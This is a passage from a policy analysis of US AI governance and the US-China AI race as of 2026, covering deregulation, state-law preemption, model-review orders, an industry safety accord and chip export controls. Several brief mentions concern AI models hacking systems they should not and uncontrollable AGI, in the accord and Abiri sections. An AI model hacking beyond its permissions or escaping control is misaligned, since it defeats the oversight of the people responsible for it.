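Companies had asked for much of this. OpenAI's submission to the White House cited China as a reason to speed up data centres, increase government use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government support. But the plan left out copyright, and in a March 2026 policy framework the administration said that training on copyrighted work was legal, though it preferred to let the courts settle the matter, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is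 Being Built in Real Time*. Despite its aim of winning the race, the plan also recommended testing frontier models for national security risks.

Some of the plan would probably have existed without the rivalry with China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", which is an ordinary economic argument that politicians also make about banking or housing.

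### The attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters warned America would lose the AI race to China without the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Nearly all senators worry about China, so the vote shows that they can take the rivalry seriously and still reject a policy justified by it. Several Republicans cared more about protecting children online and about the states' right to make their own laws.

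PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that the White House and its allies in Congress had twice failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to unrelated bills and were planning a third attempt with a package on children's safety. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some state laws as overridden by federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a law passed by Congress.

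xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker version that mostly requires companies to notify people. The legal action may have influenced that decision.

Companies also have a good reason, unrelated to China, to want a single national law, since fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, combines the two arguments when she warns that a patchwork of state laws could hurt America's global competitiveness. But the cost of following different state laws is an argument for uniform rules, which could still be strict.

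### The order that Trump postponed

Because Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit software flaws, parts of the administration came to believe in spring 2026 that the government should see such models before the public did. Officials drafted an order that would let developers voluntarily submit a model for review up to 90 days before release. Some companies wanted 14 days instead, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026).

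Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

Journalists have reported several other causes. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says he reportedly feared the voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and hand China the lead. It also quotes a source who said Trump "just hates regulation". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called too. Both run companies that the reviews could have delayed. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the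 signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

Twelve days later, Trump signed almost the same order without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that the notable changes were a review period cut from 90 days to 30 and a formal role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a battle but "lost the war". If Trump's remark about China was sincere, the race argument delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the reviews by up to 60 days.

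The order was voluntary from the start. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein found the same sentence in the draft. Trump also presents the order as a way to strengthen America's "global AI dominance", so within two weeks he had used American leadership both to stop the policy and to justify it. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", referring to Biden's safety rules.

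### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026 several AI executives were asking for a slowdown, but Trump refused. On 29 September he promised never to hold back a technology he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution, and said the US was "leading by a lot", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same day he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

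Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord at length. Each company promises four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it hacks systems it should not
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

The companies could find serious faults this way, but nobody can fine them for skipping a step. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Musk described it as "grading each other's homework". The companies had some reason of their own to be careful. The day before the meeting, OpenAI had held back its Astra 6.1 model because it failed the company's safety tests.

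A bill drafted in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would make similar checks compulsory. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the largest developers would face an outside audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The accord and the draft bill are similar enough to suggest that the companies object mainly to compulsion rather than to audits. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

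In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. Republic World reported in *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* that its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them runs the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests frontier models. Trump presented the Force as a way to keep America in the lead, and its leaders are better suited to that than to checking whether companies keep their promises.

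### Who promoted the race

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017, and which policies they have used it to support. Liu summarised the research for Transformer, drawing on newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. The table gives some of the examples.

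| When | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | limits on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors | fewer restrictions after a privacy scandal |
| Early 2020s | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as the US on AI | more military spending on AI |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 would let China take the lead | defeat of the bill |
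| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over "autocratic" Chinese AI | data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | state laws would let China "surge ahead" | no patchwork of state laws |

Other researchers have found the same pattern. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies using the race argument against competition and privacy law. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often spoke of hostility between countries as natural.

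This kind of history can show who made an argument and what they stood to gain, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the argument changed a decision. For example, the campaign against SB 1047 talked about China, but Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, did not. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* doubted that competition with China motivates most American policy and thought people stress it because it is simple.

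### What an interest does and does not show

A company that profits from a claim may still be right. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in warning about Chinese facial recognition in 2018, but Chinese companies did score at or near the top of the US government's tests of the technology that year. His argument that regulation was to blame was weaker. The US had no federal law restricting facial recognition at the time, so such a law could not have put Chinese companies ahead.

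When someone has a stake in an argument, that is a good reason to ask for evidence from other sources. The test scores of Chinese models and the text of the Five-Year Plan are such evidence, and lobbying by American companies does not make them less informative.

Interests are more useful for explaining why people who agree about the race want different policies. Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must stay ahead of China, but Nvidia wants to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies and Anthropic wants to keep those companies from getting them. Sacks cited the race when he opposed the May order, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which are in the same race, supported it. Belief in the race therefore doesn't settle many policy questions, and each policy needs a separate argument.

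Critics of race framing also have financial backers. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for work on catastrophic risks and formerly gave money to OpenAI. Liu discloses this in the article, and it doesn't make the quotations Liu collected less accurate.

### Whether deregulation helps

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether dropping safety rules would help America win the AI race, if the race is real and America should win it. He calls the belief that it would help the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions behind it.

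Abiri disputes the claim that speed creates a lasting lead, arguing that AI spreads too quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Measurements in months, which are more reliable than percentages, also point to a short lead. But an opponent can say that if America is only a few months ahead, it has no time to waste on reviews.

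Abiri argues that good rules often speed innovation up rather than slow it down, since companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. He credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison with AI is only partly convincing, because emissions rules gave customers and car makers a reason to switch to a new product, whereas a safety test for a chatbot mostly adds a step before the company can sell what it has already built. A closer parallel might be a security standard that persuades hospitals to trust AI with their records.

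Deregulation could expose a country to some dangers whether or not it stays ahead of China, so winning without safeguards may not make it safer. Abiri expects weak rules to help hackers and people who spread false information first. Later, he argues, models could help small groups design biological weapons, and in the long run a race could lead companies to deploy AGI that they cannot control. The danger from hackers is the best supported, since Mythos led a government hostile to regulation to write the June order.

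Abiri's case against giving up rules succeeds if any one of his three replies is right: a lead does not last, rules do little to slow development, or the absence of rules does more harm than the extra speed does good. But he argues against removing all oversight, while many supporters of racing object to particular rules. Someone could accept everything he says about biological weapons and still think Colorado's AI act was a mistake.

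### How much rules cost

Rules do slow some companies down. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues later estimated that it drove about a third of the apps in Google's store off the market and halved the number of new ones. Many of those apps may have been worth losing, but a fall that large suggests that regulation does not always help innovation.

Estimates for AI itself are lower. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's price. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and industry groups considered the figures much too low.

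The cost matters less for frontier developers because they are so large. The Obernolte–Trahan draft applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If each of the two yearly audits cost $5 million, an invented and deliberately high figure, the smallest of these companies would spend about 2% of its revenue on them. A company earning $50 billion would spend 0.02%.

Delay is the more serious problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the May order, accept that a 90-day wait is a real burden in a fast-moving field. Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December. Holding every American model back for 90 days would have cut that public lead to three days, while a 30-day review would have left 63 days.

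| Review before release | American lead in public models |
|---|---|
| None | 93 days |
| 30 days | 63 days |
| 90 days | 3 days |

This calculation probably exaggerates the harm. During a review, the developer can use the new model for its own research and start training the next one, so its engineers lose much less than 90 days. The review would also delay Chinese companies, which cannot copy a model's answers until they can use it. Developers already spend weeks testing a model before release, and a government review could take place at the same time. The delay would not grow from one model to the next unless companies needed the early sales to pay for further research. Still, a company that volunteers for a long review will lose customers to American rivals that do not, which is a good argument for applying the rule to everyone.

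### China's rules for its own companies

China was already regulating AI more heavily than Biden had when Sacks complained that Biden had not asked whether China would do the same. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This is close to the licensing system that Sacks feared in America.

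A technical standard published in 2024 requires companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. By the end of 2024 regulators had registered 302 services. The process can be slow. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but had to wait more than five months, until the end of August, to open it to the public. Regulators also tightly control AI in finance, transport and public services, according to UTS (2025), an Australian university.

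DeepSeek developed R1 under these rules. A country can therefore impose compulsory checks before release and still produce models that alarm its rivals. It is less clear whether the checks have held back Chinese developers. Chinese models are behind American ones, and censorship may be part of the reason, but the shortage of advanced chips is a more obvious cause.

The Chinese rules also leave developers considerable freedom. They apply to services for the public, so a company can train a model and use it for research without approval. The assessments mainly check for political and other forbidden content, rather than for dangerous abilities such as attacking a power station. Chinese regulators also worry about growth, and in 2023 they softened a draft of the rules after companies and scholars objected. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the final version also promotes home-grown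 chips, software and training data.

American companies have used China's rules as a warning. Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia AI, told senators not to adopt "regulations that China has put in place". That is a fair objection to political censorship, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that America must avoid regulation because China has none. Senators who hear both arguments might reasonably ask which parts of the Chinese system a company means.

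### What voters think

Most American voters do not seem to accept that the country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup did the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that wants America to win the technology competition with China, so the group had no obvious reason to want this result.

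Republican voters feel much the same, according to a poll published in May 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and so has an interest in the result. Kahn reports that 79% of these voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. Questions like these mention no drawbacks, which makes it easy to say yes. But the same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters also asked the president to require government testing and approval, so the demand does not come only from the wording of the poll.

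The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, are harder to interpret because people voted on many things besides AI. When AI did come up, it was often because of data centres and their effects on electricity bills, water and land. A voter who opposes a nearby data centre may have no view on whether China is ahead. The industry had also spent heavily on its side of the argument. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

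The change since the summer is clearer in Congress. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. They later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, about two weeks after the elections, Trahan set out a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reports. Her party will control the House from January. A bill that leaves strict state laws in place would give the companies very little of what they have spent two years requesting on the grounds that the US must beat China.

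## Chip exports: one aim, opposite policies

People who agree that America must win the AI race disagree about whether to sell advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "America must win the global AI competition" in his written testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). That same week John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said Nvidia's disregard for national security had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang has lobbied for years to sell chips to China, and Moolenaar has long campaigned to keep them out. Each position makes sense because the two men mean different things by winning.

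### Deny or sell

People who want to deny China chips define winning as having far more computing power than China. American export policy used to aim at keeping rivals a couple of generations behind. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned that approach in a speech on 16 September 2022, saying that for technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). A company with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers, so a rival short of chips should fall behind. On this view, selling a good chip to China is a mistake even at a high price.

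David Sacks and others who favor selling chips to China define winning as having the world, China included, build its AI on American technology. Nvidia's chips run on its own software platform, CUDA, and developers who have written programs for CUDA must redo much of that work to use another company's chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors.

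The two aims conflict mainly over China. A government can sell chips to Europe and deny them to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, describes a similar policy. In a November press release, BIS (2026) promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while protecting sensitive technology. Huang also accepts a limit, since he told senators that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first. But older chips would still add to China's computing power, so anyone who wants the largest possible lead would refuse to sell those too.

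### Four years of changing rules

The table shows how American policy has moved between the two aims. It draws on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

| Date | What the US government did | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Deny |
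| October 2023 | Covered weaker chips and Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Deny |
| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model parameters | Deny China, ration many others |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Deny |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule | Sell |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Sell |
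| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allowed sales of the better H200, case by case | Sell |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies, and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule | Deny |

Nvidia responded to the 2022 controls by designing slightly weaker chips for China, but the 2023 rule covered those too. That rule left unclear whether Chinese companies could rent time on chips owned by others. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

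Biden's diffusion rule would have let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, set limits for most other countries, and kept the ban on sales to China. Chip companies and friendly governments protested, and no administration enforced the rule.

The H20 was Nvidia's next chip for China. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, after Huang lobbied the president in person. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick. Lutnick's remark about addiction then angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20.

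The H200 is about six times as fast as the H20, though two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Trump approved its sale to vetted Chinese customers on several conditions. Exports could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States, where they were tested and the government collected a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

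This time China held up the trade. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries in August, but each buyer had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that many could handle about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days. Nvidia had still sold China $2.4 billion of chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

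### The position in December 2026

American policy is now moving back towards denial. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempts the recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies.

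Exporters also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the kind of customers that supporters of selling want to win. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the new rules could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but that Nvidia's Colette Kress expected no loss because so many other customers are waiting for chips. Even if Kress is right about revenue, a Malaysian company that can't get a licence may turn to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

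The administration itself is divided. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies disagree, and notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules.

Congress may soon make denying chips to China harder to reverse, through three bills that are not yet law. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add them to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The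 Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment.

A year earlier Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a milder measure from the same annual bill. The change is due in large part to a scandal over Huang's affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for passing Nvidia chips to China. Some American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal revived the push for tighter controls. The scandal gave Congress a reason to distrust Nvidia, but no new evidence about which policy is more likely to keep America ahead.

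### Chinese chips and the shortage

China still makes few AI chips. Nvidia has nearly two-thirds of the world's supply and Huawei 3%, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in Head Topics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though other analysts thought it could make many more. Kessler's figure is a third of the number of H200s later held in Hong Kong. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that the company's best chips were a generation behind American ones.

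These figures show that China can't yet replace the chips it is missing, but they don't show that the controls are the reason, because Chinese chipmakers were already behind in 2022. The restrictions on equipment probably matter a great deal, because Chinese factories can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. They have to use older machines, which take more steps and waste more chips.

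Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to having less computing power for training. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. DeepSeek's admission of a fault in its own product is the most convincing of these statements, because executives may complain to get help from Beijing or looser rules from Washington. None of the statements measures how many months the controls have delayed Chinese developers.

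### Smuggled and rented chips

Huang told senators that, "regretfully", he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records.

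A recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. This evidence is useful because anyone can examine the published models. But the patterns don't show whether a developer used smuggled chips or rented chips in Malaysia, which many companies believed was legal before November.

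Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless, because smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's support and are hard to gather in the large numbers that frontier training requires. Fakti.bg's *White House Downplays Risk Surrounding Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the White House economist Kevin Hassett said older chips in the wrong hands would reduce America's advantage only briefly, because the technology improves so fast. This argument is stronger for a single shipment than for a steady supply.

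### Whether the controls hastened self-sufficiency

*Great Power Antinomies* argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and presents DeepSeek's R1 as a dilemma for their supporters. If the ban worked, R1 shows that China doesn't need American chips, and if DeepSeek got banned chips, the ban failed. But DeepSeek may have used American chips that weren't banned when it bought them. It said it trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia made for China and could legally sell there until October 2023. If so, R1 shows how much a good team can do with a small number of slightly weaker chips, but doesn't show much about how it would have managed without them or what it could have done with more.

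China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made self-reliance in chips a goal of its industrial plan the next year. The controls changed customers' behaviour. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia, but now they had a strong reason to help Huawei improve. The controls have therefore probably hastened self-sufficiency, but judging by Huawei's 3%, Chinese output is still far from making up for the lost imports.

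Since 2025 the Chinese government has also kept American chips out. It discouraged purchases of the H20, held back the H200 and told chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip*. This seriously weakens the argument for selling, which assumes that China will accept dependence if the chips are good enough. American policy has made dependence look unwise, since a Chinese company that relied on the H20 lost its supply in April 2025 and one that rented chips in Malaysia may lose them now. Bans make China less willing to buy when the United States next offers to sell, and any sales that do go through give China some of the computing power that the bans were meant to deny it.

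### China's mineral controls

China has also used export controls. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment, and about 80% of natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The dates below come mostly from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

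| Date | What China did | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Biden's wider chip controls |
| April 2025 | Restricted seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics | Trump's tariffs |
| October 2025 | Broadened the rare-earth controls | A US rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries |
| November 2025 | Suspended many of these measures for a year | A trade truce between Trump and Xi |
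| November 2026 | Extended the suspensions into January 2027 | The Shenzhen summit |

The order of events suggests that China restricted minerals to retaliate and bargain. If its main aim had been to get ahead in AI, it would have had little reason to suspend the controls when Trump agreed to a truce. The controls helped push Washington to back down in 2025, which may encourage China to use them again. China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, but five days after the Shenzhen summit it extended the pause on its minerals ban.

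Retaliation can still be part of a race, because rivals in an arms race also respond to each other. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as snowballing, and adds that none of the competitors has a clear idea of what winning would look like. The mineral controls fit the snowballing pattern well, but tariffs set off one round of them, so they are evidence of a wider trade conflict as much as of an AI race.

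### China's draft controls on AI

The draft controls that China published on 16 October 2026 are harder to explain as retaliation. They cover 23 AI technologies, along with 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one provision would restrict exports of the core technology of some models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. It would apply to models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Other provisions would ban exports of some technologies, such as AI agents that serve national defence.

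The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent misuse, such as writing malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that Chinese analysts called the draft a routine update for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thought it was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries where China has a growing edge. China has used the list as leverage before, adding algorithms to it in 2020 after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

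The draft would still let foreign customers use Chinese models over the internet, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would protect its most valuable know-how while encouraging the world to use its AI, much as BIS says it wants to do with American technology. The draft is better evidence of a technology race than the mineral controls are, because it suggests that Beijing believes it has advantages worth protecting, though the final version may differ.
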